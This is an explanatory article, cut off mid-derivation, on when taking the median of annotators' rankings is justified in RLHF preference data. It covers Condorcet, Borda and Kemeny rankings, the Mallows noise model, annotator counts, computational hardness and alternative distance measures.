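# When is it right to take the median of annotators' rankings? Noise models and single-peaked preferences in AI training from human feedback

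## What does it mean to take the median of annotators' judgments?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly large language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. A developer cannot write down a formula for good advice, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. The developer collects many such choices, turns them into a numerical score, and trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

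The annotators who make the choices are typically paid workers, though some projects use an AI judge instead. Annotators often disagree, but the language model receives only one score for each answer, so someone has to decide how to handle the disagreement. An old approach from statistics and voting theory is to take the median, the judgment in the middle. The median of a set of numbers is a familiar idea, but the median of a set of rankings can mean several things, and each meaning needs its own assumption about why annotators differ.

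### How judgments become a reward model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Then they collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, which scores each response. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. RLHF became well known through ChatGPT. Today it is one stage in a longer training process, and it matters most for qualities such as style, which nobody can check against an answer key.

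Preference data usually consist of comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. The researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so four responses gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the score of response y, the model sets the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′ at

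$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma(r(y) - r(y')) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response's score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. A comparison that the reward model gets right by two points adds about 0.13 to that sum, and one it gets wrong by two points adds about 2.13.

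The formula has no symbol for the annotator, so every comparison counts towards the same r, whoever made it. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method therefore treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of one common truth.

Developers can combine the annotators' judgments at several points. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists combining them as a separate step, between collecting the rankings and fitting the reward model. The simplest method is a majority vote on each pair. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three scores that lay closest together, averaged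 them and rounded the result. If five annotators had given −3, −1, 2, 2 and 3, the recorded preference would be 2, and the scores of the two annotators who preferred the first response would be discarded. If even the three closest scores differed by more than 2, the researchers dropped the pair. They report high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and give this filtering as one of the reasons, so the figure is weak evidence of how far the annotators agreed before the filtering.

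A developer can also skip this step and fit one model to all the comparisons pooled in a single dataset. Under ideal conditions, the resulting compromise resembles a Borda count (defined below). Another option is to combine the judgments later. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes estimating a separate set of reward parameters for each annotator and then taking the median of each parameter across annotators.

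Taking a direct median requires that several annotators judged the same responses and that the dataset records each annotator's answers separately. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a comparison of annotator pools, reports that such data are scarce. In PRISM, a dataset built to capture diverse preferences, each conversation has one participant, so no two people rate the same item. One exception is MultiPref, which has four annotations for each of its 10,461 comparisons.

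### Five annotators and three responses

Suppose five annotators each rank the same three responses, a, b and c, and also score them out of ten.

| Annotators | Ranking, best first | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | a, b, c | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Two | b, c, a | 2 | 9 | 3 |

Such a collection of rankings is called a profile. We can compare the responses in it pair by pair. Three of the five annotators prefer a to b, the same three prefer a to c, and all five prefer b to c. A majority therefore prefers a to each of the other responses, which makes a the Condorcet winner.

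A Condorcet winner need not exist. If one annotator had ranked the responses a, b, c, another b, c, a, and a third c, a, b, there would be a two-to-one majority for a over b, for b over c, and for c over a. This loop is called a Condorcet cycle. It arises from combining the rankings, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives two equivalent definitions of the Borda count. In the first, with three responses, each annotator gives two points to their favourite, one to the runner-up and none to the last. In the second, a response earns a point each time an annotator ranks it above another response. Response a gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, b gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and c gets 2. So b comes first under Borda, although a majority prefers response a, because two annotators ranked a last. If those two had ranked the responses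 b, a, c instead, a would have won by 8 points to 7, even though every annotator's preference between a and b would have stayed the same.

### Three medians

The median of a set of numbers minimizes the total distance to them. (The mean minimizes the total *squared* distance, which is why one extreme value can move it so far.) A median of rankings can be defined the same way, given a distance between rankings. The usual choice is the Kendall distance, the number of pairs of responses that two rankings put in opposite order. For example, the distance between the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a is 2, because they disagree about a and b and about a and c.

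The median ranking, also called the Kemeny ranking, is the one with the smallest total Kendall distance to the annotators' rankings. In the example, the ranking a, b, c is at distance 0 from three annotators and distance 2 from the other two, for a total of 4. The ranking b, a, c is at distance 1 from all five, for a total of 5. The other four rankings have totals of 6, 9, 10 and 11, so the median ranking is a, b, c.

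Counting pair by pair gives the same total. Ranking a above b contradicts two annotators, ranking a above c contradicts two, and ranking b above c contradicts none. The median ranking is the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. When the majorities form no cycle, it agrees with the majority on every pair. When they do form a cycle, any ranking must contradict at least one majority, and in the three-annotator loop above, three rankings tie for the minimum.

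A second kind of median uses scores instead of rankings. The five scores for a are 6, 6, 6, 2 and 2, with a median of 6. The median is 5 for b and 1 for c, so a comes first. The mean puts b first, at 6.6 against 4.4 for a, because b's two scores of 9 pull its mean up. Taking the median of each component separately, as here, is called a coordinate-wise median. The proposal to combine reward parameters applies the same operation to the numbers inside a reward model, such as the weight each annotator's reward gives to brevity.

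Finally, one can take the median of the annotators' favourites. Suppose the responses lie on a line in the order a, b, c, say from most cautious to most forthcoming, and each annotator likes responses less the further they lie from the annotator's favourite on either side. A profile for which such a line exists is called single-peaked, the line is its axis, and each annotator's favourite is their peak. The example is single-peaked because three annotators peak at a and prefer b to c, and the other two peak at b. The median-peak rule selects the middle peak along the axis. Here the peaks in order are a, a, a, b, b, so the rule selects a.

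All three medians favour a, largely because three of the five annotators in the example think alike, which can be enough to decide the result under any rule of this type. One stricter marker is enough to break this agreement between the medians. If one of the three gave 4, 3 and 1 instead of 6, 5 and 1, the rankings and peaks would not change, so the median ranking and the middle peak would stay the same. But the scores for a would be 6, 6, 4, 2 and 2, with a median of 4, while the median for b would still be 5. The median score would then favour b because one annotator uses the scale differently.

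The median-peak rule has its own weakness, because its result depends on the choice of axis. If two annotators peak at a, one at b and two at c, the middle peak is b when the axis is ordered a, b, c, but a when it is ordered b, a, c. The rule therefore requires that a right order exists and that somebody knows it.

These medians therefore have different justifications. The case for the median ranking usually rests on a noise model. The best known is the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less probable the further it is from the true one. The case for the middle peak rests on annotators' real preferences being single-peaked, and doesn't assume that annotators make errors. A median of scores requires annotators to use numbers in roughly the same way.

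### Error and disagreement

The reason annotators differ determines which of these cases a developer can make. They may be trying to find the same answer and making different errors, or they may want different things. Here, noise means only the gap between what an annotator reports and the judgment they meant to express.

Agreement rates cannot show whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That rate would result if every comparison had a right answer and each annotator independently had about a 16% chance of missing it. If instead nobody made mistakes, but 84% of annotators preferred one response and 16% the other on every comparison, two annotators drawn at random would also agree about 73% of the time.

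*Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on AI judges, has notation that describes the problem in general terms. Let p_h be the probability that annotator h prefers the second of two responses. If p_h is 0 or 1 for every annotator, their preferences are stable and any split reflects real disagreement. If p_h is 0.6 for everybody, each annotator wavers in the same way. With one label from each randomly drawn annotator, a developer can estimate only p, the average of p_h over the population. Both cases can have the same p, and the estimate from m labels then has the same variance, p(1 − p)/m, so more annotators will not separate them. Asking the same annotators again would help, though a mistake that somebody makes consistently would still look like a preference.

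There is good evidence that some of the variation is error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even among annotators who understood the task similarly and were trying to rate consistently. Evidence for real disagreement is harder to interpret, because error alone can produce a high rate of split votes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, after setting aside pairs where all of them were indifferent or had only slight preferences. If four annotators with the same values each erred independently on 16% of comparisons, they would fail to be unanimous on about half of all pairs. The comparison is rough because the two datasets and their annotators differ.

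The annotators' role matters as much as the cause of their differences, and Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the extension model, annotators stand in for the system's designers and try to answer as the designers would. In the evidence model, they provide information about something independent of the designers, either a fact or a community's views. In the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the wider population, so a judgment counts because of who made it, whether or not it matches any standard.

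InstructGPT is Coyne's main case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they preferred annotators who agreed with them. An annotator can then be wrong, because the right answer is whatever the researchers would have said. Annotators can also be wrong when they supply evidence about a fact. If a, b and c are three answers about the dose of a medicine, the three-to-two vote for a over b contains at least two mistakes, unless a and b are equally good, in which case the vote hardly matters. Combining votes reduces error here. If each annotator is independently wrong 16% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only about 3% of the time.

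In the population where a 16% minority sincerely prefers the other response, the same majority vote removes the minority from the data without improving accuracy. This is why a noise model has to assume a true ranking at its centre, from which it measures every annotator's error. Without a common standard, we can still calculate a centre, but it has no meaning.

Community standards are an awkward middle case. An annotator who is asked whether most people would find a song lyric offensive can be wrong, since there is a fact about what most people find offensive. If annotators are instead asked whether they find it offensive themselves, they report their own reactions, and the developer learns how those reactions are distributed. Coyne therefore recommends passing on the percentage of annotators who say yes, and reserving a single yes or no for facts and for extension.

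Where reasonable people persistently disagree and neither a fact nor a social standard settles the question, Coyne rules out the evidence model and leaves the extension and authority models. Whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy is a case for authority. Annotators can still make mistakes in such cases because they get tired, misread a response or click the wrong button. But each mistake is a departure from that annotator's own ranking, and five annotators may have five different rankings. Averaging away the mistakes would then recover five opinions without resolving their disagreement. A developer who uses the median to resolve it needs to argue that the median is a fair way to do so, which can't be shown by estimating how often annotators make mistakes.

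## Under which noise model is the median ranking the most likely truth?

Suppose that one ranking of the responses is correct, as it might be for several summaries of an article that differ only in accuracy, and that annotators depart from it only by mistake. Which ranking is most likely to be correct, given the annotators' reports, depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Under one old and simple model of these mistakes, the median ranking is the most likely.

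Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses, a and b, each annotator is right 60% of the time, and 55 of them prefer a. This vote is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable if a is better as it is if b is better. The probability of the data under a hypothesis is called the hypothesis's likelihood, and the method of maximum likelihood picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. For two responses, that means following the majority.

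### Condorcet's annotators and the Mallows model

The Marquis de Condorcet extended this reasoning to several options in 1785. His imagined voter compares every pair of options separately and gets each comparison right with the same probability p, above one half. If the comparisons form a cycle, the voter throws them all away and starts again.

Take m responses, which form m(m − 1)/2 pairs. A ranking that reverses d of those pairs has a probability proportional to p multiplied by itself once for each correct pair and 1 − p multiplied by itself d times. Compared with the true ranking, each reversed pair therefore costs a factor of (1 − p)/p. If we write φ for this factor, σ\* for the true ranking and σ for the annotator's, the result is the Mallows model:

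$$P(\sigma \mid \sigma^*) = \frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}}{Z}.$$

Here d is the Kendall distance and φ is the dispersion. At φ = 0 every annotator reports the true ranking, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. The model is still commonly used. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) use it in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* to simulate benchmark tasks, each of which gives a noisy version of the true ranking of a set of AI agents.

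The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it is the sum of φ to the power d over all possible rankings. To calculate it, build a ranking by inserting the responses one at a time, from the truly best to the truly worst. The i-th response can stay behind the i − 1 better ones already in place or jump ahead of any number of them, and each one it jumps reverses one pair. Its insertion therefore contributes a factor of 1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1), whatever happened before. Multiplying the factors gives

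$$Z = \prod_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 + \varphi + \dots + \varphi^{\,i-1}\right).$$

For three responses, the normalizing constant of the Mallows model is (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²), which equals 2.625 at φ = 0.5. If the true ranking is a, b, c, an annotator then reports it with probability 1/2.625, or about 38%. The two rankings with one reversed pair each have probability 19%, the two with two reversed pairs each have just under 10%, and the complete reversal has about 5%.

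The rankings that put a above b have a total probability of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/2.625 = 2/3, and b comes above c equally often. But a comes above c with probability (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/2.625 = 0.76, so an annotator is less likely to confuse the best response with the worst than with the runner-up. Condorcet's voter has the same 2/3 chance of being right on every single comparison, but starts over whenever the three comparisons form a cycle. This happens in 22% of first attempts. Most of those cycles contain a wrong answer about a and c, so discarding them removes more wrong answers than right ones for that pair.

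### From likelihood to distance

Now let n annotators report the rankings σ₁ to σₙ. The derivation begins by assuming that they are all aiming at the same true ranking, so that there is a single unknown σ\* to estimate. If they also err independently, the probability of the whole profile is the product of the individual probabilities:

$$P(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n \mid \sigma^*) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\sigma_i \mid \sigma^*).$$

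Independence would fail if, for example, several annotators misread the same ambiguous guideline. Multiplying the probabilities of their rankings would then count their shared mistake as several pieces of evidence.

The next step replaces each factor with the Mallows formula, which assumes that the probability of a report depends only on how many pairs it reverses. An annotator is then as likely to swap the best two responses as the worst two, and as likely to miss an obvious difference between neighbours as a subtle one. Elkind and Shah (2014), in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, call the model "somewhat unrealistic" and attribute its popularity partly to the convenience of controlling the noise with one parameter.

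Finally, all annotators must have the same dispersion φ. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) states this condition explicitly: the result holds when every voter has the same level of error. The exponents then add up:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma_i,\sigma^*)}}{Z} = \frac{\varphi^{\,D(\sigma^*)}}{Z^n}, \qquad D(\sigma^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(\sigma_i,\sigma^*).$$

Z is the same whichever ranking is true, since relabelling the responses does not change the sum. Because φ is below 1, a higher power of φ is smaller. The likelihood is therefore highest for the median ranking, which by definition has the lowest D, the total distance to the annotators' rankings.

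The median ranking has the highest likelihood at every value of φ between 0 and 1, so a developer who is sure that the model holds can choose it without knowing how careless the annotators are.

The likelihood is the probability of the annotators' reports given a ranking, but the developer wants the probability of a ranking given the reports. Bayes' theorem makes the two proportional if every ranking was equally probable beforehand (a uniform prior). A developer who already had reason to expect one response to be the best, perhaps because a stronger model wrote it, would have to weigh that expectation against the reports, and the median ranking might not be the most probable.

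The result took just over two centuries to assemble. Condorcet saw that the majority's pairwise preferences give the most likely ranking whenever they are consistent, but his procedure for breaking cycles works reliably only with three options. Colin Mallows published the probability model in 1957, and John Kemeny proposed minimising the total distance in 1959. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, connected these ideas and credited Condorcet with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking, now named after Kemeny.

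### The most likely ranking and the most likely best response

Condorcet also believed that a response that beats every other by a majority is most likely to be the best. Young points out that this is not always true, and that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate. The earlier example shows this with five annotators, three of whom rank the responses a, b, c and two b, c, a. With a uniform prior, the probability of each possible true ranking is proportional to φ to the power of its total distance from the annotators' rankings.

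| Possible true ranking | Total distance | Probability at φ = 0.5 | Probability at φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 | 55.4% | 23.2% |
| b, a, c | 5 | 27.7% | 20.9% |
| b, c, a | 6 | 13.9% | 18.8% |
| a, c, b | 9 | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| c, a, b | 10 | 0.9% | 12.3% |
| c, b, a | 11 | 0.4% | 11.1% |

The median ranking a, b, c is the most probable in both columns. To find the probability that a is the best response, we add the probabilities of the two rankings that put a first. At φ = 0.5 this gives 57%, against 42% for b. At φ = 0.9 it gives only 37%, against 40% for b, so b is the response most likely to be best even though the most likely ranking puts a first.

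This happens because b heads the second and third most probable rankings, whereas the other ranking headed by a fits the votes poorly. The best-fitting ranking, which a heads, has most of the probability when annotators are careful, but when they are careless the probability spreads out, and b's two good rankings together become more probable than a's one.

The switch happens where φ⁴ + φ⁹ equals φ⁵ + φ⁶. For φ between 0 and 1, this simplifies to φ³ + φ = 1, which gives φ ≈ 0.68. An annotator with that dispersion orders neighbouring responses correctly 59% of the time, so b is the better choice only if the annotators do little better than chance.

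When φ is close to 1, the response most likely to be best is the Borda winner, which here is b. In this case φ to the power D is roughly 1 − D(1 − φ), so a response is more likely to be best if the total distances of all the rankings it heads have a smaller sum. This sum is 4 + 9 = 13 for a, 5 + 6 = 11 for b, and 21 for c. With any number of responses, disagreements about the order of the remaining ones add the same amount to every response's sum. The sums therefore differ only because of the number of pairwise comparisons each response lost, and the response that lost fewest has the highest Borda count. As φ approaches 0, almost all the probability falls on the rankings with the smallest total distance, so the response most likely to be best is at the top of a median ranking.

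Elkind and Shah credit both limits to earlier work by Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, who corrected Young's analysis. Young meant to assume that the truth is a ranking, but his calculation treated the pairs as independent and so allowed the truth to contain cycles. With three responses, this error does not change which response is chosen, because once one is on top, only one pair remains, and one pair cannot form a cycle. With four responses it can change the choice. For the three rankings a, b, c, d; d, a, b, c; and c, d, b, a, the calculation that allows cycles leaves a and d tied in both limits, while the one restricted to rankings chooses d. The five annotators above are a counterexample to Elkind and Shah's remark, made when describing their simulations, that the Borda winner and the top of the median ranking always coincide when there are three options.

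So a developer who wants only the best response needs some idea of φ, which the median ranking does not require. For cases where φ is unknown, Elkind and Shah propose returning every response that is the most likely to be best at some value of φ. In the running example, this rule returns both a and b. In their simulations with five or seven voters and five or seven options, it returned a single option more than 80% of the time. They drew the votes from the Mallows model itself, so the figure measures how often the two criteria conflict when the model is right.

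Adding annotators also reduces the conflict. If ten times as many annotators split in the same proportions, 30 to 20, every total distance is ten times as large and the switch moves from φ = 0.68 to about 0.96. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) prove a general result in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* that, given enough votes from the Mallows model, the median ranking and the Bayesian choice of a best option both put the truly best one first.

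### How many annotators does it take?

The most likely ranking can still be wrong. With five annotators, three responses and φ = 0.5, a calculation over all possible profiles shows that the median ranking is the true one only about 59% of the time, compared with 38% for a single annotator's ranking.

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, ask how many votes a rule needs to return the true ranking with a given probability. They prove that under the Mallows model, taking the median ranking, with ties broken at random, needs no more votes than any other rule. They also give an example of another noise model in which the maximum-likelihood rule needs more votes than some other rule, so the Mallows result does not follow from maximum likelihood alone.

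Their estimate of the number rests on majorities. If the majority is right about every pair, then the majorities form no cycle and the median ranking is the true ranking. For each pair, the expected share of annotators who order it correctly exceeds the share who get it wrong by at least

$$\delta = \frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance that n annotators fail to produce a correct majority on a given pair to e^(−nδ²/2). Adding this up over all the pairs shows that the chance of any failure is at most ε if

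$$n \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2}\,\ln\frac{m(m-1)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

For three responses, φ = 0.5 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives 74 annotators. This is more than necessary, since calculating the exact chance of a wrong majority for each of the three pairs shows that 33 are enough. The constant in the paper's proof is too small by a factor of four, because the proof applies the inequality as if each vote shifted the margin by half as much as it does. That constant would give 24 annotators, but even with 25 the chance of failure is about 8%.

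The number of responses, m, affects the requirement much less than the noise does. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, going from three responses to nine raises the requirement from 74 to 119, and a hundred responses would need 208. With three responses, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the requirement from 74 to nearly 3,000. Caragiannis and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows at the same logarithmic rate, so no rule can make the requirement grow more slowly with m.

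Other methods that always agree with consistent majorities share the logarithmic guarantee. The Borda count has a weaker proven guarantee, in which the number of annotators grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Ranking responses by how many annotators put them first requires a number of annotators that grows exponentially with the number of responses. With nine responses and φ = 0.5, an annotator puts one of the two worst responses first in about one of every 170 rankings. Hundreds of people might therefore vote before this method has any evidence about which of the two is better, even though every full ranking contains such evidence.

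These figures are large for preference data. HelpSteer3 and MultiPref, for example, have at most five annotators for each comparison. At φ = 0.5, the median of so few rankings improves on one person's judgment but is still often wrong. It comes close to the truth only when the annotators are careful, as at φ = 0.1, where each one already reports the true ranking of three responses 82% of the time.

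### Computing the median ranking

The obvious way to find the median ranking is to add up the distances from every possible ranking to the annotators' rankings and pick the one with the smallest total. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, nine have 362,880, and twenty have more than two billion billion.

Cycles in the majority preferences make the median ranking hard to find. Without them, the ranking follows the majorities. The preferences can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from one response to another whenever a majority prefers the first, weighted by the size of that majority. Finding the median ranking then means reversing a set of arrows with the smallest total weight so that no cycle remains. Reversing one arrow can break several cycles, so the arrow with the smallest weight in one cycle may be the wrong one to reverse overall.

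In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that finding a median ranking is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a time bounded by a fixed power of the number of responses, and finding one would prove that P equals NP, which most researchers think is unlikely. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that the problem is already hard with four annotators, but they left the case of three open. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026), a preprint from July, proves that it is hard with three as well. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, found the proof, and Peters simplified it and had it formally checked in the proof language Lean. Adding two annotators with exactly opposite rankings changes no majority margin, so the problem is also hard for every larger odd number of annotators. It is easy only with one annotator, whose ranking is the median, or with two, when either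 person's ranking is a median.

However, all these results concern what happens as the list of responses grows. InstructGPT's contractors never ranked more than nine at a time, and a computer can check all 362,880 rankings of nine responses in moments. A program can also avoid checking every ranking. When a group of responses fills the bottom places, its best order doesn't depend on how the responses above it are arranged, so the program can solve small groups first and reuse the answers for larger ones. Nine responses form only 512 groups, counting the empty one. Finding the response most likely to be best is also NP-hard in general, but it is just as manageable for nine responses because it takes one sum over the same 362,880 rankings.

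Longer lists arise when developers rank whole AI systems on a leaderboard. Even then, finding the median ranking is usually easier than in the worst case. If the votes come from the Mallows model, Braverman and Mossel's efficient algorithm finds it with high probability. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) presents a method that does not need this assumption. The method first identifies pairs whose order must be the same in every median ranking, which happens when the majority for one candidate is strong enough to outweigh the effect of any candidates that could be ranked between the two. It then searches only the remaining orders. Phung and Hamel report exact solutions for up to a thousand candidates.

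## What happens to the median ranking when the noise is of another kind?

The median ranking is the most likely truth if annotators err independently and equally often around one true ranking, and if each pair an annotator reverses makes their ranking less probable by the same factor. Real annotators could break any of these conditions. Some departures only mean that a developer needs more annotators, but others make the median ranking wrong no matter how many annotators there are.

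### Counting places instead of pairs

The Kendall distance is the number of reversed pairs. Spearman's footrule, another common distance, is the total number of places the responses move between the two rankings. Between a, b, c and b, c, a, response a moves two places and the other two move one each, so the footrule distance is 4.

If the probability of a report falls exponentially with its footrule distance from the truth, the earlier derivation still works with this distance, so the most likely ranking is the one with the smallest total footrule distance to the reports. Putting a response at position j adds |p − j| to that total for each annotator who ranked it at position p, and the sum of these terms is smallest when j is the response's median position. In the running example, with three annotators for a, b, c and two for b, c, a, the median positions are 1 for a, 2 for b and 3 for c,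 so the footrule also gives a, b, c.

Two responses can have the same median position, but a ranking must give them different places. Finding the ranking with the smallest total distance from the annotators' rankings is then an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, which a computer can solve quickly even for long lists. No similarly fast method is known for the Kendall distance.

The two distances sometimes give different rankings. Caragiannis and colleagues construct a profile of eleven votes: four for a, b, c; two for b, a, c; three for b, c, a; and two for c, a, b. Six of the eleven voters prefer a to b, six prefer a to c, and nine prefer b to c, so the median ranking is a, b, c. But more voters rank b first than a (five against four), and more rank b in the top two (nine against eight). The footrule puts b first, because b, a, c has a total footrule distance of 22 and a,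 b, c has 24.

With enough annotators, choosing the wrong distance may do no harm. Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, study the family

$$d_\alpha(\pi,\sigma) = \sum_{y} |\pi(y) - \sigma(y)|^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where π(y) is the position of response y in ranking π. The footrule is the case α = 1, and larger exponents penalise long moves more heavily. The Kendall distance is not a member. Suppose annotators draw their rankings independently from one model of this family, with a common centre and a probability proportional to e^(−βd) for some β above 0. Alimohammadi and Asgari state that the ranking with the smallest total distance then converges to the true centre as annotators are added, even if the developer measures distance with a different exponent from the one behind the data.

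They argue that a better response is more likely than a worse one to appear in the top j places, for every j. Swapping two responses that are in the wrong order therefore always lowers a ranking's expected total distance. The proof is valid only when the exponent α is at least 1, because it assumes that the gap |j − s|^α − |j − t|^α, where s < t, never shrinks as j grows. When α is 0.5, the gap shrinks once j exceeds t.

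Exponents below 1 occur in practice. Alimohammadi and Asgari fitted the model to experts' rankings of ten college teams and estimated an exponent of about 1.1 for basketball and 0.44 for football, where weak teams more often rise far above their usual place. They also fitted it to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and estimated an exponent of 0.76. On the sushi data, the learned distance did only slightly better than the Kendall distance, ordering 51.6% of pairs correctly in held-out rankings compared with 51.1%.

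### Which rules have a noise model at all?

One can also start from a voting rule and look for a noise model that would justify it. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, first presented in 2005, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) ask which rules have such a model if the votes must be independent and follow the same distribution.

The Borda count gives the maximum likelihood estimate of the best response under the following noise model. One response is truly the best, and the probability of an annotator's ranking is proportional to 2 to the power of the Borda points it gives that response. With three responses, an annotator puts the best one first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7, and orders the other two at random. Multiplying over all annotators gives 2 to the power of the response's total Borda score, so the Borda winner has the highest likelihood.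 In the running example, a has 6 points and b has 7, so the reports are twice as probable if b is the best as they are if a is.

The Mallows model with φ = 0.5 gives the best of three responses the same probabilities of being ranked first, second and last as Conitzer and Sandholm's model does. Yet under the Mallows model a was more likely than b to be the best, by 57% to 42%. The difference comes from how the annotators ranked the other two responses. If a is the best, the remaining pair is b and c, and all five annotators put b ahead of c, which is easy to explain if b really is better. If b is the best, the remaining pair is a and c, on which the annotators split three to two. The unanimous vote on b and c is therefore evidence for a under the Mallows model. It is not evidence under Conitzer and Sandholm's model, where annotators order the remaining pair at random. So a developer who has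 measured only how often annotators find the best response does not yet know whether to use Borda or the Mallows model.

A rule called Bucklin has no such noise model. It ranks responses by how far down the annotators' lists one must go to find the response on more than half of them, which is essentially its median position, and breaks ties by the size of that majority. Conitzer and Sandholm rule it out with a simple test that it fails. If one ranking has the highest likelihood for each of two sets of votes, it must also have the highest likelihood for both sets together, because the likelihoods multiply.

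Bucklin fails this test when annotators rank five responses. In one group, two annotators report a, b, c, d, e and one reports b, a, c, d, e. Bucklin returns a, b, c, d, e. In a second group of four, two report b, d, a, c, e, one reports c, e, a, b, d, and one reports c, a, b, d, e. Bucklin again returns a, b, c, d, e. But when we pool the groups, five of the seven annotators have b in their top two and only four have a, so b moves ahead of a.

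The median ranking and the footrule ranking both pass this test, because total distances add up when groups are pooled. So minimising the total distance to annotators' positions gives the most likely ranking under some noise model, but sorting responses by their median positions doesn't under any noise model. Whether a rule fits a noise model can also depend on whether the developer wants a ranking or a winner. Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, gives the most likely ranking under one noise model, but no noise model makes its winner the most likely best option.

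### Rules that work under many noise models

A developer rarely knows the noise model, so a rule that works under many models would be more useful than one that is ideal under a single model. Caragiannis and colleagues require only that a rule's probability of returning the true ranking approach 1 as the number of votes grows, which they call accuracy in the limit. They consider every noise model in which rankings closer to the truth are more probable, however fast the probability falls with distance.

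With enough annotators, the median ranking recovers the true ranking when the noise follows the Kendall distance, the footrule, or the maximum displacement, which is the largest number of places that any response moves. For each of these distances, if a is truly better than b, then among all rankings within any given distance of the true one, at least as many put a above b as put b above a. Closer rankings are more probable, so a majority of a large crowd will order each pair correctly. These majorities are consistent with one another, so the median ranking follows them. A developer who uses the Kendall distance when the noise follows the footrule will therefore still find the true ranking with enough annotators.

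The median ranking can be wrong when the noise is based on a different distance from the one in the Mallows model. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah give an example in which the truth is b, a, c. Four ninths of annotators report it correctly, three ninths report a, b, c, and two ninths report a, c, b. The truth is the most common report, but five ninths of annotators put a above b, so with a large crowd the median ranking is a, b, c. Every mistaken report in this example puts a first. Under Mallows noise, as many annotators would report b, c, a as a, b, c, and their mistakes about a would partly cancel.

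In that example, one could find the truth by choosing the most frequent ranking, a rule that Caragiannis and colleagues call modal ranking. They prove that, within a broad class of rules that includes Borda and the median ranking, only modal ranking is accurate in the limit for every distance.

The guarantee is of little use for preference data because it requires a very large number of annotators. With nine responses and Mallows noise at φ = 0.5, only about one annotator in 148 reports the true ranking exactly. Five annotators would return five different rankings more than 99% of the time, so modal ranking would produce a five-way tie. Modal ranking can also move a response down when annotators move it up. If four annotators report b, a, c and three report b, c, a, the result is b, a, c. If two of the four then move a up to first place, b, c, a becomes the most common report and a falls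 from second to last.

### Annotators of unequal accuracy

The Mallows derivation gave every annotator the same φ. To see what changes when some are more careful than others, begin with a single pair, a and b, and let annotator i be right with probability p_i. Each vote for a multiplies the odds that a is better by p_i/(1 − p_i), and each vote for b divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

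$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The most likely answer is the one with the greater total weight. An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One 90% annotator therefore outvotes five 60% annotators, but not six. An annotator who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight because their vote is evidence for the other response.

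The same weights apply to whole rankings. If annotator i follows a Mallows model with dispersion φ_i, the logarithm of the likelihood is

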